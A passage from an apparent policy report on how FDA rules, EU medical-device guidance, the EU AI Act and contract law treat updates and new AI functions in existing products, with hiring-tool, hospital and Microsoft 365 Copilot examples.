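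p₁ and p₂ are the old and new sensitivities. With 500 emergencies per version, the result is 1.0 + 3.8 = 4.8 points, and the update passes. With 200, the same observed sensitivities give 1.0 + 6.0 = 7.0 points, and the update fails. Each new version is compared with the original device, so the maker can't lose another 5 points with the next retraining.

If the update passes, the maker revises the labeling, tells users, documents the change and releases it without a new submission.

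The FDA then changes the example. After a different round of retraining, the false alarm rate and sensitivity are the same as before, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins, which the old model couldn't do. The maker wants to advertise this ability and needs a new submission to do so, because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions.

In this example, the model gained a capability by accident. The example is less clear about a maker that notices the new ability, says nothing and ships the model anyway. Saying nothing shouldn't be enough to keep the change under the old authorization. If alarms start to sound before patients become unstable, clinicians are getting a different signal, and the earlier question about clinical function still applies.

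Other examples from the same guidance show how narrow a plan can be:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Works with more smartphones whose cameras meet a set specification | Uses a heat-sensing camera, or gives its analysis directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, but with a different way of establishing the correct answers |
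| Software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Catches more misplaced tubes and works with more X-ray machines | Also looks for collapsed lungs |

The feeding tube case is the most instructive for anyone adding AI functions. The maker trains a new function, which examines the lungs, on the same image database, and it performs as well as the old one. It still needs a new submission because the FDA agreed only to better detection of misplaced tubes.

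### Reviewing a plan instead of a product

The obvious objection is that under a PCCP the FDA reviews a method, and the maker later judges for itself whether the test results are good enough. In an ordinary submission, the FDA sees the changed device and its results before the device reaches patients. Even if the maker later files a new submission for some other reason, the FDA wants a summary of the changes made under the plan but doesn't intend to review their adequacy again. A flaw in the plan could therefore affect every update. For example, if the acceptance criteria cover only average sensitivity, a retrained model could get worse for a small group of patients and still pass.

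The reply is that the FDA does review the changes, because it has to be satisfied about each one before it authorizes the plan. The maker must still generate the evidence that it would otherwise have submitted, and keep it on file. Fixing the pass marks in advance also stops a company from looking at disappointing results and then deciding that a different measure was the important one.

Section 515C also limits how far an unreviewed change can spread. Another company that uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The updated version becomes a valid predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later 510(k).

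The reply works well for a change like the monitor's, where the goal is narrow and the maker can count the errors. It is weaker for models that update themselves or adapt to each hospital, since there may be no single finished version to test. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates, and it suggests that makers set firm limits on how much the software can change. In November 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorized any device that adapts continuously. It is unclear whether it has done so since.

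RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who looked at AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). They called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices. IntuitionLabs, a software company, cites the consultancy Innolitics as finding that 10.2% of new AI clearances had an authorized plan by 2025.

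The share among all AI devices in use is probably lower, because many reached the market before Congress created the plans, so a hospital should not assume that its vendor has one. IntuitionLabs quotes a Congressional Research Service count of about 1,450 authorized AI devices by June 2026.

### Europe's test for older devices

The most detailed European guidance on software changes covers only "legacy devices", which came under the EU's old device directives. That guidance, *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of national representatives, and isn't legally binding. Transitional rules let legacy devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, but only if their design and intended purpose don't change significantly.

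An American maker that makes a significant change files a new 510(k) for the changed device, while a European maker can no longer rely on the old certificate for that device and has to certify it under the newer, more demanding Medical Device Regulation. The certification body can't issue a revised version of the old certificate. It can only confirm in writing that a change is not significant.

For software, a change is significant if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

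- Is there a new or major change to the operating system or another component?
- Does the change affect the architecture, the database structure or an algorithm?
- Does an automatic control loop replace something that the user had to enter?
- Is there a new medical feature, user interface, connection to other equipment or way of presenting data?
- Does the change make the balance of benefit and risk worse?

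Bug fixes and security updates are normally not significant, as in the United States. A maker can also add non-medical functions, such as printing, another language or a barcode reader, and keep the old certificate, as long as they don't worsen the balance of benefit and risk. A new medical function that may change a patient's diagnosis or treatment is significant. The extra measure on the FDA's brain monitor would probably count as significant under this test too.

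MDCG also lists "improved image clarity" among the non-medical features. That is reasonable for a sharper display, but it would not be for an AI filter that cleans up scans, which could remove a small lesion or create something that looks like one. The general condition about benefit and risk should catch these errors, but only if the maker tests for them.

The flowchart and its accompanying text treat algorithms differently. Under the flowchart, any change to an algorithm is significant, which would include all retraining. The text focuses on changes that may alter the diagnosis or therapy. This difference may not matter much for a diagnostic model, since there would be little reason to retrain it without changing anyone's result. But for a model that only manages a scanner's battery, it could determine whether retraining counts as a significant change.

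In some respects the European test is stricter than the FDA's. Under it, replacing a keyboard with a touchscreen or presenting medical data in a new format is a significant change, whereas the FDA would ask whether either change created a serious risk or affected clinical function. On that interpretation, an AI feature that summarized a legacy monitor's readings in writing would be significant even if it never suggested a diagnosis.

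In other respects it is more lenient. The question about benefit and risk covers only harm, while the FDA also counts large improvements. A correction that a national authority has assessed and accepted is not significant, even if it changes the design, whereas an American manufacturer that modifies a device to reduce a known risk will often need a new 510(k).

The MDCG guidance has no equivalent of a PCCP, so the maker of a legacy device can't get a series of significant changes authorized in advance and keep the old certificate. The maker can narrow the intended purpose by dropping a condition or a group of patients, which doesn't count as a significant change. Adding a condition or a group of patients does count, and so does offering a professional tool to the general public, even if the code is unchanged.

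## Testing the change under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a single test for updates to many kinds of software, from tools that rank job applicants to AI in medical devices. The test applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two main groups. The first is products that EU safety law covers and that an outside body must assess, along with the AI components that keep those products safe. The second is systems whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

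A provider can treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does preparatory work. CERRE notes that an authority can overrule that decision. An update can also make the decision wrong. A tool that files CVs by date is doing preparatory work, but once it starts scoring them, it probably no longer is.

The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. But contracts that companies sign now may still be running then, so it makes sense to plan for the test now.

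### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

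The timing of a change is usually obvious, except when a vendor tries out a new version on real people. Suppose it sends 5% of a customer's job applications to an updated model and compares the results. According to CERRE, this might count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate route for that, which requires a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to extend this route to AI in products such as medical devices. A vendor that runs a trial on real applicants without telling them would be taking a risk if it treated the trial as exempt research.

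The second condition makes the conformity assessment the baseline for judging changes, so the same update can be a substantial modification for one vendor but not for a competitor that described and assessed it in advance. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broad first assessment takes more work than a narrow one but leaves room for more changes later.

The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. A change can affect compliance with these requirements without breaching any of them. CERRE's examples are retraining that alters accuracy for some groups of people, and new functions that let a system use outside tools and act with less supervision. CERRE also calls the definition "direction-neutral" because a modification could take a system out of the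 high-risk category.

Taken literally, the definition might therefore cover an improvement. CERRE suggests that official guidance should focus on new functions that bring new or greater risks, and on changes that significantly affect performance, bias, robustness or how well people can interpret the results. That seems sensible, but the word "significantly" isn't in the definition. A change of purpose can count even if it doesn't affect compliance.

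Under Article 43(4), the modified system needs a new conformity assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats the modified system as new.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes two kinds of assessment, one done internally by the provider and one involving an outside body. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems for which outside bodies have a role. The vendor of a hiring tool therefore decides whether its own update is substantial and, if so, does the new assessment itself. An authority may inspect the paperwork later, but nobody outside the company has to approve the update before its release.

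Providers must describe in their technical documentation the relevant changes they make to a system over its life. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this duty into questions for providers. It asks how they define a relevant change and distinguish it from a minor one, who was responsible for the change, when it happened, what the justification was, and whether it was a substantial modification. A customer could ask a vendor the same questions.

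### Changes planned in advance

For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider predetermined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that the FDA authorizes those plans, while the provider of a hiring tool approves its own.

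Ferrario and Hatherley include periodic retraining here as well as continuous learning, as long as the provider defines beforehand the permitted updates and the expected shifts in performance. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

The exemption is harder to apply to a system that drifts. A provider might be able to promise that accuracy will stay between 88% and 94% without being able to predict how the model will change within that range or whose applications will fare differently. *AI Agents Under EU Law* asks whether a provider has "foreseen" drift that is bounded but unpredictable, and says that the Commission had not yet addressed the question. The paper traces the difficulty to the assessments, which assume that a system can be tested at one point in time and shown to stay within the assessed limits.

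An accuracy range alone looks like a weak basis for the exemption, because Article 43(4) refers to changes the provider has determined, not just to limits on their results. A provider would have a better case if it also fixed the kind of data the model may learn from, the checks each new version must pass, and separate limits for different groups of people.

### The product rules behind the test

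CERRE traces the concept to the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 guide to EU product rules. Under the guide, a modified product counts as new if it meets three criteria:

- The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the product available, or puts it into service where the rules cover that.

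Under the guide's parallel test for software, companies can treat updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. If a modification requires a new assessment, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for the parts that the modification didn't affect. For a hiring tool with a new video feature, that could mean reusing the security tests but not the bias tests.

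The Blue Guide's second criterion, that a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, has no exact counterpart in Article 3(23). An update that only makes a hiring tool fairer does neither, so it isn't a substantial modification under the Blue Guide. It might be one under the AI Act, because it affects how the tool meets a requirement. The Act's preamble links its concept of substantial modification to the older product rules, which is a good argument for reading the two together and excluding pure improvements. But the Blue Guide isn't binding, and no court has settled the point.

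The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements, has almost the same definition as the AI Act. CERRE describes draft Commission guidance that applies it to software updates. The main question in that guidance is whether an update brings new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The factors include whether it:

- opens a new route for attackers
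- makes a new kind of attack possible
- changes the likelihood or impact of a risk the maker already knew about

The guidance was still a draft when CERRE wrote in June 2026, and it deals only with security. If a hiring tool gained the ability to open links in CVs, an attacker could plant a malicious link, so the update might well be substantial under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Retraining that changes which applicants reach the shortlist would matter under the AI Act but probably not under the Cyber Resilience Act. A vendor can use the same method for both laws, but can't assume that an update that passes one law's test will pass the other's.

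### When a customer becomes the provider

The provider has most of the duties under the Act, and it isn't always the company that built the system. Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. Article 25(1)(c) applies the same rule to anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose, such as a company that turns a general chat system into a CV filter. The new provider must carry out a conformity assessment and meet the other obligations, even if it is a retailer or hospital that has never developed software.

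The original provider is then no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", in the words of the 2026 amendment. It remains responsible for the copies that other customers haven't modified. It also has to cooperate closely with the new provider. The amendment spells out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation good enough to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways the system fails
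- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The amendment also added these duties to the list of obligations whose breach can lead to fines. A customer that takes over as provider can therefore rely on more than goodwill when it asks for test results.

The original provider can avoid the duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exception suits the maker of a general chat system but is a poor fit for the vendor of a hiring tool, which is high-risk from the start. CERRE wants clearer rules on where such a restriction should appear and whether the provider must also support it with technical safeguards.

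Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs. The amended text explicitly includes suppliers of AI models. It exempts publicly available free and open-source tools and components, except general-purpose models. Article 25(4) has no opt-out for suppliers that forbid high-risk use, and CERRE says it is unclear whether such a supplier could still have duties under it.

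The parties may not know that a modification has happened. CERRE finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider, and it is unclear how far providers have to monitor what customers do. A vendor with thousands of customers connecting through a programming interface may have no practical way to find out.

### The retailer's hiring tool

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The conformity assessment covered one purpose, ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a set profile of skills. The HR department later uses the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion. It also adds a feature that analyzes candidates' video recordings and recommends who would suit the job.

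CERRE considers these changes, taken together, likely to be a substantial modification unless they were anticipated in the first assessment. Separating them is useful because they meet the definition in different ways.

Using the tool for promotion decisions about existing staff changes its assessed purpose, because Annex III lists promotion as a separate use. CERRE thinks a move from one listed use to another can generally count as a substantial modification. The retailer also gives the tool performance reviews and attendance records, which were not in the original model's training or validation data. Even if promotion had been part of the assessed purpose, the new data could affect the tool's accuracy and bias.

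Adding video analysis arguably leaves the tool's purpose unchanged, since it still ranks applicants for the same jobs. The stronger argument for a new assessment is about compliance. Video can cause errors that a CV can't, such as marking someone down for an accent or bad lighting, and the original tests didn't cover them. A new assessment might not be enough if the feature tries to infer candidates' emotions, because the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, with narrow exceptions.

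In both cases the retailer becomes the provider because it made the change, even if its HR department thought it was only getting more use out of something it had already paid for.

CERRE then describes four smaller changes and leaves the answers open.

The retailer might keep using the tool only for outside candidates but extend it to every vacancy. This is still recruitment, so it stays within a single Annex III use, and CERRE calls such cases ambiguous. The wording of the assessment should decide whether the purpose has changed. If the vendor assessed the tool for entry-level shop jobs, the purpose has changed, because a profile that works for shelf-stackers is little evidence that the tool can rank accountants. If the assessment covered "retail recruitment" and included tests on a range of jobs, the purpose probably hasn't changed.

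**Routine retraining.** HR periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. This may barely change overall performance while shifting results between groups. For example, a tool that shortlisted 30% of men and 30% of women might shortlist 36% of men and 24% of women after retraining. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the overall rate is still 30%, and a provider that monitors only that rate would miss the change. An assessment that allows for retraining therefore also needs a limit on the gap between groups.

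CERRE recommends generally keeping routine changes like this outside the regime, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. Its members would benefit from that, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appears, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents. The recommendation is reasonable for retraining that stays within tested limits, but harder to defend when the provider never set such limits.

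**New weights and a lower cut-off.** HR uses the vendor's settings screen to change how much each factor counts and lower the score needed for the shortlist. Although the vendor built these controls for customers to use, it foresaw the change in the legal sense only if its assessment covered the settings the retailer chose. A careful vendor would test a range of settings and prevent customers from going outside it. Without that limit, a manager could turn the retailer into a provider just by changing the settings.

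**Replacing the underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. The vendor remains the provider. CERRE says the answer depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the update or the exemption for learning systems covers it. The exemption looks like a poor fit because the change came from replacing the model, not from the model learning.

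The remaining question is whether the vendor planned for the change. Hosted models are retired quickly, so a vendor can foresee having to replace one. But if its documentation says only that it will upgrade the model from time to time, the vendor has predicted the replacement and not its effects. A better plan would set out the tests that any new model must pass before it reaches customers, with results broken down by applicant group.

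### The hospital's chain of systems

CERRE's hospital case, described earlier, is harder to handle under the Act because one vendor's planned update to a surgical risk model can make another vendor's ward monitor perform worse.

The full example has four systems. The risk rating also goes to an advisory system in the operating room, which suggests how much anaesthetic to give and is more cautious with high-risk patients. The ward monitor sets tighter alarm limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest, to spare staff constant false alarms. A fourth system uses the monitor's output when helping staff allocate beds and decide on discharges.

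For example, suppose the monitor sets tight alarm limits for anyone with a risk above 10%, and the old model overestimated the risk for many elderly patients. A 78-year-old who would have scored 12% now scores 8%. The new score is more accurate, but it causes the monitor to loosen the alarm limits, and nobody has tested the looser limits on patients like this one. If the patient deteriorates, the alarm may sound later than it would have before the update. Meanwhile, the apparent drop in risk may lead the bed system to favor an early discharge.

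Article 3(23) doesn't handle this well because it concerns a change to "an AI system". The vendor had planned its change to the first system, and nobody changed the other three. Taken one at a time, none of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification, although the patient's care is different and possibly worse.

Treating the four as a single larger system, with the hospital responsible for the combination, would be one solution, but CERRE doesn't go that far. It says it isn't obvious where to locate the modification or how to divide responsibility between the vendors and whoever connected their products, and it wants official guidance. It points to two existing duties that could help: the written agreements required under Article 25(4) and the provider's duty to monitor a system after release.

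Until there is guidance, the hospital is best placed to catch the problem, because it may be the only party that knows how the systems connect. Its baseline record should list which outputs feed into which systems. When one vendor changes what a score means, the hospital can then rerun its saved cases through the whole chain, not just the updated system.

### Staying below the threshold

A new assessment costs money, which gives companies a reason to look for changes that don't require one. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs.

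A deployer that wants a system to behave differently can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Or it can steer the existing model with prompts that contain only a few examples or none. The effect may be the same, but Yew and colleagues hypothesize that a deployer that uses prompts can argue that it hasn't really changed the system and so hasn't become the provider. The Act was too new for them to document much of this behavior.

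The argument should fail on the wording of the Act, because Article 3(23) refers to the effect of a change and doesn't mention the technique. CERRE's list of changes that can alter a system's risks includes revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. In practice, though, the company that benefits from the argument is also the first to judge it, and an authority might never review its judgment.

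A simple numerical threshold could make matters worse. For general-purpose models, the Commission already treats a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute as a sign that the modifier has become a provider. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests building on that criterion for updates to high-risk systems, but extending it to changes in how the system behaves. The extension is essential because rewriting a prompt takes almost no computing power, so a threshold based on computing power alone would miss the changes that Yew and colleagues are worried about.

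They also expect some providers to define the intended purpose as narrowly as they can. A narrow purpose requires less testing, but it makes a customer's ordinary use more likely to go beyond what was assessed, which would shift the provider's duties to the customer. CERRE describes the opposite approach, a broad assessment, and a vendor's choice between the two may depend on how much its customers notice. A retailer that plans to use a hiring tool for all its vacancies should check that the instructions don't limit the tool to shop jobs.

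Yew and colleagues recommend clearer technical standards and suggest that the EU consider requiring independent risk assessments. Independent assessment would more directly address the problem of the same company making a change, classifying it and assessing the result.

### When the rules start to apply

Like the transparency rule, the other high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2026 amendment replaced the original start date of 2 August 2026 with these dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

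The rules for medical devices may still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it can limit some of the AI Act's duties, including those in Article 25. The rules on who becomes the provider could therefore differ between a hospital's devices and a retailer's hiring tool.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly on or after the relevant start date. According to the preamble in the official text on EUR-Lex, if one unit was lawfully on the market before that date, later units of the same type and model can go on sale without a new certificate, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

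A grace period that depends on an unchanged design may not last long for software that changes every few weeks. The date of a change also matters. A vendor that adds video analysis to an existing hiring tool in November 2027 can keep the tool outside the high-risk rules for now, but if it adds the same feature in January 2028, the whole tool probably has to comply, including its unchanged parts. Vendors therefore have a reason to release their biggest additions before the deadline, and customers should look closely at features released in the last few months of 2027.

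The amendment doesn't define "significant design change", but the preamble to the original Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". That standard is awkward to apply to older systems, because they have never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no record of which changes the provider foresaw.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 96* shows that the Commission is legally required to write guidelines on substantial modification. The news service MLex reported in *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* that several sets of AI Act guidelines were due to be developed that year. In June 2026, CERRE still described the ones on substantial modification as forthcoming. No final version seems to have appeared since, but a company facing a borderline case should check. The amendment sets 2027 deadlines for guidance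 on monitoring after release and on the overlap with product law, but no deadline for the guidelines on substantial modification.

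## Checking whether the contract allows the addition

A contract check has to establish separately whether the contract lets the vendor change the product and whether the customer's earlier acceptance binds the customer to the changed product and any new terms or price.

Suppose the vendor of a hospital's referral tool adds a function that ranks letters by urgency, and posts "AI terms" that allow it to train models on those letters. The contract may well allow the new function, because online software contracts commonly let vendors add features, but that doesn't mean the hospital has agreed to the training.

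Whether the contract allows a new AI function usually depends mostly on three clauses. The licence sets out who may use the software and for what. If its definition of "software" includes "updates and new versions", the function normally comes under the old licence, with the old price and limits on liability. If the definition leaves out "new modules", the vendor may need a separate agreement for the function, which the customer can decline.

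An automatic-update clause lets the vendor install new versions without asking each time. Vendors often also promise not to materially reduce what the product does, but that doesn't protect customers from functions they didn't want. The hospital couldn't rely on the promise, because its tool still sorts letters by department.

A variation clause lets one side, nearly always the vendor, change the contract's terms, often just by posting a new version online. American courts have been more suspicious of this clause than of the other two.

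### When an old licence meets a new technology

Two American copyright cases show how judges read a licence when a party uses the work in a technology the parties hadn't discussed. In 1939 Igor Stravinsky licensed *The Rite of Spring* to Disney, which used it in *Fantasia*. The licence allowed Disney to record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for use in a motion picture. When Disney released the film on video in 1991, the publisher Boosey & Hawkes, which had acquired Stravinsky's rights, argued that the licence didn't cover video.

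In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, disagreed. The judges asked which reading of the words was more reasonable, without starting from a presumption for either side. They concluded that a licence for a motion picture could reasonably include the same picture on video, and that it was up to Stravinsky to negotiate an exception if he wanted one. The court also noted evidence that people in the film business already knew in 1939 of a small home-viewing market.

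*Random House v. Rosetta Books* (2001) had the opposite outcome. Authors including Kurt Vonnegut and William Styron had given Random House the right to "print, publish and sell the work in book form". Rosetta later made its own deals with the authors to sell e-books, and a federal judge in Manhattan refused Random House's request to stop it. The contracts dealt separately with book-club editions and Braille, which would have been unnecessary if "book form" already meant every kind of book. The judge also thought that e-books, with their searchable text and links, were a different medium from print, whereas *Fantasia* on video was still a film. The Second Circuit upheld the refusal in 2002, though only at a preliminary stage of the case.

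Both disputes were about what a licensee may do with someone else's work. For software, the closest parallel is the licence customers give their vendor to use their documents. If the contract lets the vendor use a hospital's letters "to provide the service", that permission plausibly covers a function that summarizes the letters for the hospital's own clerks. Training a model for other hospitals is much harder to justify under that wording, which ties the use to this hospital's service.

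If the contract says "to provide and improve our products", the vendor has a far better argument. The hospital could reply that nobody was thinking about AI training when it signed, but the reasoning in *Boosey & Hawkes* suggests this wouldn't be enough on its own. The parallel isn't exact, and other courts may read licences differently. For personal data, a contractual licence or a changed privacy policy must also satisfy data protection law.

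### Notice, silence and continued use

Vendors often treat a customer's continued use of a service as acceptance of new terms. The leading American decision on this is *Douglas v. Talk America*. Joe Douglas got his long-distance telephone service from AOL, which sold that business to Talk America. Talk America posted a revised contract on its website that added extra charges, an arbitration requirement, a ban on class actions and a clause applying New York law. Douglas paid automatically by credit card and had no reason to visit the site. When he learned of the charges and sued, the trial court ordered him to arbitrate under the new contract.

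The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order in July 2007. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendments Unilaterally Posted to Website* (Kim, 2007) explains that the court treated the revised contract as an offer, which Douglas couldn't accept without knowing that it existed. The judges wrote that customers have "no obligation to check the terms on a periodic basis". Anyone who tried would have had to compare the old and new contracts word by word. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2007), the court also reasoned that Douglas would have had no reason to open the contract even when visiting the website.

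The court didn't decide whether continued use can ever count as acceptance, but it said that if it can, the company must first give proper notice. According to FindLaw's *Existing customers must be notified when a company changes their contract terms*, the judges didn't list which forms of notice are good enough, though they distinguished earlier cases in which companies had written to customers by mail. A mention of "updated terms" in the release notes therefore looks like a poor substitute for an email.

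The ruling also doesn't make clear whether AOL's original contract let the company change terms by posting new ones. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendment Without Notice*, assumes that it did and that the court rejected the change anyway.

*Harris v. Blockbuster* dealt with such a clause. Blockbuster ran an online film rental service, and under an arrangement with Facebook it began showing some customers' rentals to their Facebook friends. Harris sued under a federal privacy law, seeking $2,500 for each violation, according to WilmerHale's *Stakes Remain High in Online User Agreement Case*. Customers had ticked a box to accept Blockbuster's terms when they joined, according to Disputing's *Texas Federal Court Finds Blockbuster's Online User Agreement Illusory*. Those terms required arbitration, ruled out class actions, and let Blockbuster change any term at any time.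 Changes took effect when posted, and customers who kept using the site were treated as agreeing to them.

In April 2009 a federal judge in Texas refused to send Harris's case against Blockbuster to arbitration. *Stop Saying “We Can Amend This Agreement Whenever We Want”!* (2009), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's reasoning that Blockbuster could change any part of the contract on its own, as long as it posted the change first. Because Blockbuster could drop its promise to arbitrate at will, the promise was "illusory", and Harris wasn't bound to arbitrate either.

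The rule has limits. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, has said that an arbitration agreement may be illusory if one party can avoid it unilaterally. Vendors can write their contracts to avoid this problem. In 2002 the Texas Supreme Court upheld Halliburton's arbitration program because the company had to give notice of changes and couldn't apply them to disputes it already knew about.

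*Harris* is closer to an AI update than *Douglas* is, because the dispute began when an existing service started doing something new with customers' data. But the ruling decided only where Harris could sue, and *Douglas* was about new terms. Neither court held that a vendor needs new agreement before it adds a function, so a customer who objects to the function itself has to look elsewhere in the contract or in consumer law.

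Goldman describes three imperfect ways for a website to change its terms. It can ask every user to agree again, but some will refuse and dormant users won't answer. It can reserve the right to make changes after giving notice, preferably with a real right for users to reject them and leave. It can also apply the new terms only to new customers, which Goldman considers the only method certain to work legally, though the website must then manage several contracts at once. The equivalent for an AI function is to keep offering existing customers a version without it, which is also more expensive to maintain.

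### Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive

EU law sets explicit conditions for changing the product. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers digital content and services that businesses supply to consumers, in many cases even if the consumer provides personal data instead of money. Article 19 applies where the supply continues over time, as with a subscription, and the consumer made the contract in 2022 or later. The supplier may make a change that goes beyond keeping the product up to the required standard only if:

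- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it
- the consumer pays nothing extra for it
- the supplier tells the consumer about it clearly and comprehensibly

If the change makes the consumer's access or use worse in more than a minor way, the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. In these cases, the supplier must tell the consumer reasonably in advance what will change, when it will change, and what their options are. The notice must be in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email.

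However, the consumer loses this right to leave if the supplier lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still meets the required standard. An old version that no longer receives necessary security updates probably wouldn't qualify.

If a home office suite receives a security patch and an AI writing assistant on the same day, the patch is normally outside Article 19 because the supplier needs it to keep the product up to standard. Article 19 does cover the assistant, so the contract must give a valid reason for adding it. Examples in the directive's preamble include adapting to a new technical environment or to a growing number of users. A clause such as "We may add features from time to time" looks weak because it allows the supplier to make changes without giving a reason.

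The ban on extra cost is clear during a subscription but less so at renewal. The preamble says these rules don't cover cases where the parties make a new contract. A supplier could add the assistant for free in January, raise the price at an automatic renewal in April, and argue that the April price belongs to a new contract. The consumer would answer that the renewal only continued the old one.

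Article 19 also gives limited help to people who just don't want AI. An assistant that keeps covering the text or slows down an old laptop might affect use enough to justify ending the contract, but one that sits unopened in a menu probably doesn't, however strongly the customer objects. The supplier still has to tell the customer about the addition.

### The Microsoft 365 dispute

The Australian case over Copilot, described earlier, mostly concerns acceptance. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled roughly 2.7 million subscribers by showing them the cheaper "Classic" plan only once they had started to cancel. Microsoft raised the Personal plan's price by 45%, to A$159 a year, and the Family plan's by 29%, to A$179. The ACCC doesn't claim that Microsoft had no right to add the assistant.

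The regulator's example is a customer who bought a Personal plan in April 2024. An email on 9 January 2025 announced the AI features and the new price. A second email, on 13 April, gave the amount of the next payment, and the subscription renewed at A$159 on 19 April. Unlike Douglas, this customer was notified, so the dispute is about what the notice left out.

In November 2025, soon after the ACCC sued, Microsoft (2025) apologized to subscribers and said it "could have been clearer" about Classic, the version without AI. It offered a refund to customers who received its email and switched to Classic by 31 December 2025. The refund covered the price difference since their first renewal after 30 November 2024. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reported that the offer could cost Microsoft up to A$175 million if a large share of customers switched. The Australian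 law firm Maddocks (2025) noted that the offer wasn't part of a settlement. The ACCC is still seeking penalties.

Microsoft has since filed a defence admitting that neither the emails nor its October 2024 blog post mentioned Classic, according to Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026). But it argues that delivering new features is "the essence of a subscription software model", and that Copilot was therefore part of what subscribers had signed up for. It describes Classic as a temporary "retention offer" for people already leaving, and as a static product that it would eventually discontinue. It also says that its emails explained how to manage or cancel a subscription, and that a January 2025 blog post did mention Classic.

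Maddocks expects these arguments to be hard to sustain. An Australian court will look at the overall impression the emails gave an ordinary reader, and an email that lists a customer's choices but omits a cheaper one may be a misleading half-truth. The firm also thinks the subscription argument helps explain why Microsoft added Copilot but doesn't answer the complaint about the omission. That seems right, because even if subscribers should expect the product to evolve, they can't have chosen the more expensive plan over one they didn't know about.

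Microsoft is right that Classic is a lesser product. It gets regular security updates but may not get new features, so subscribers who refuse the AI may also give up later improvements unrelated to AI. This is a poor reason to leave the plan out of the email, which should have explained the drawback instead.

The ACCC's case does not appear to have reached judgment yet. In search results, it can be mistaken for *Peters v Microsoft*, a November 2026 ruling in which the Federal Court dismissed a consumer law claim against Microsoft over emails. Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft*, reports that the claim arose from one man's correspondence with the company about a "browser-security concept". The ruling is unrelated to Copilot and does not indicate how the ACCC's case will end.

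Two European authorities are looking at similar conduct. One is Britain's CMA, which began investigating in July 2026, has made no finding and plans an update by the end of the year. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft added Copilot partway through existing subscriptions at no extra charge, then moved customers to more expensive plans at renewal unless they opted out. An annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without. The CMA is using existing consumer law because Britain's new rules on subscription contracts aren't due until spring 2027, according to TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*.

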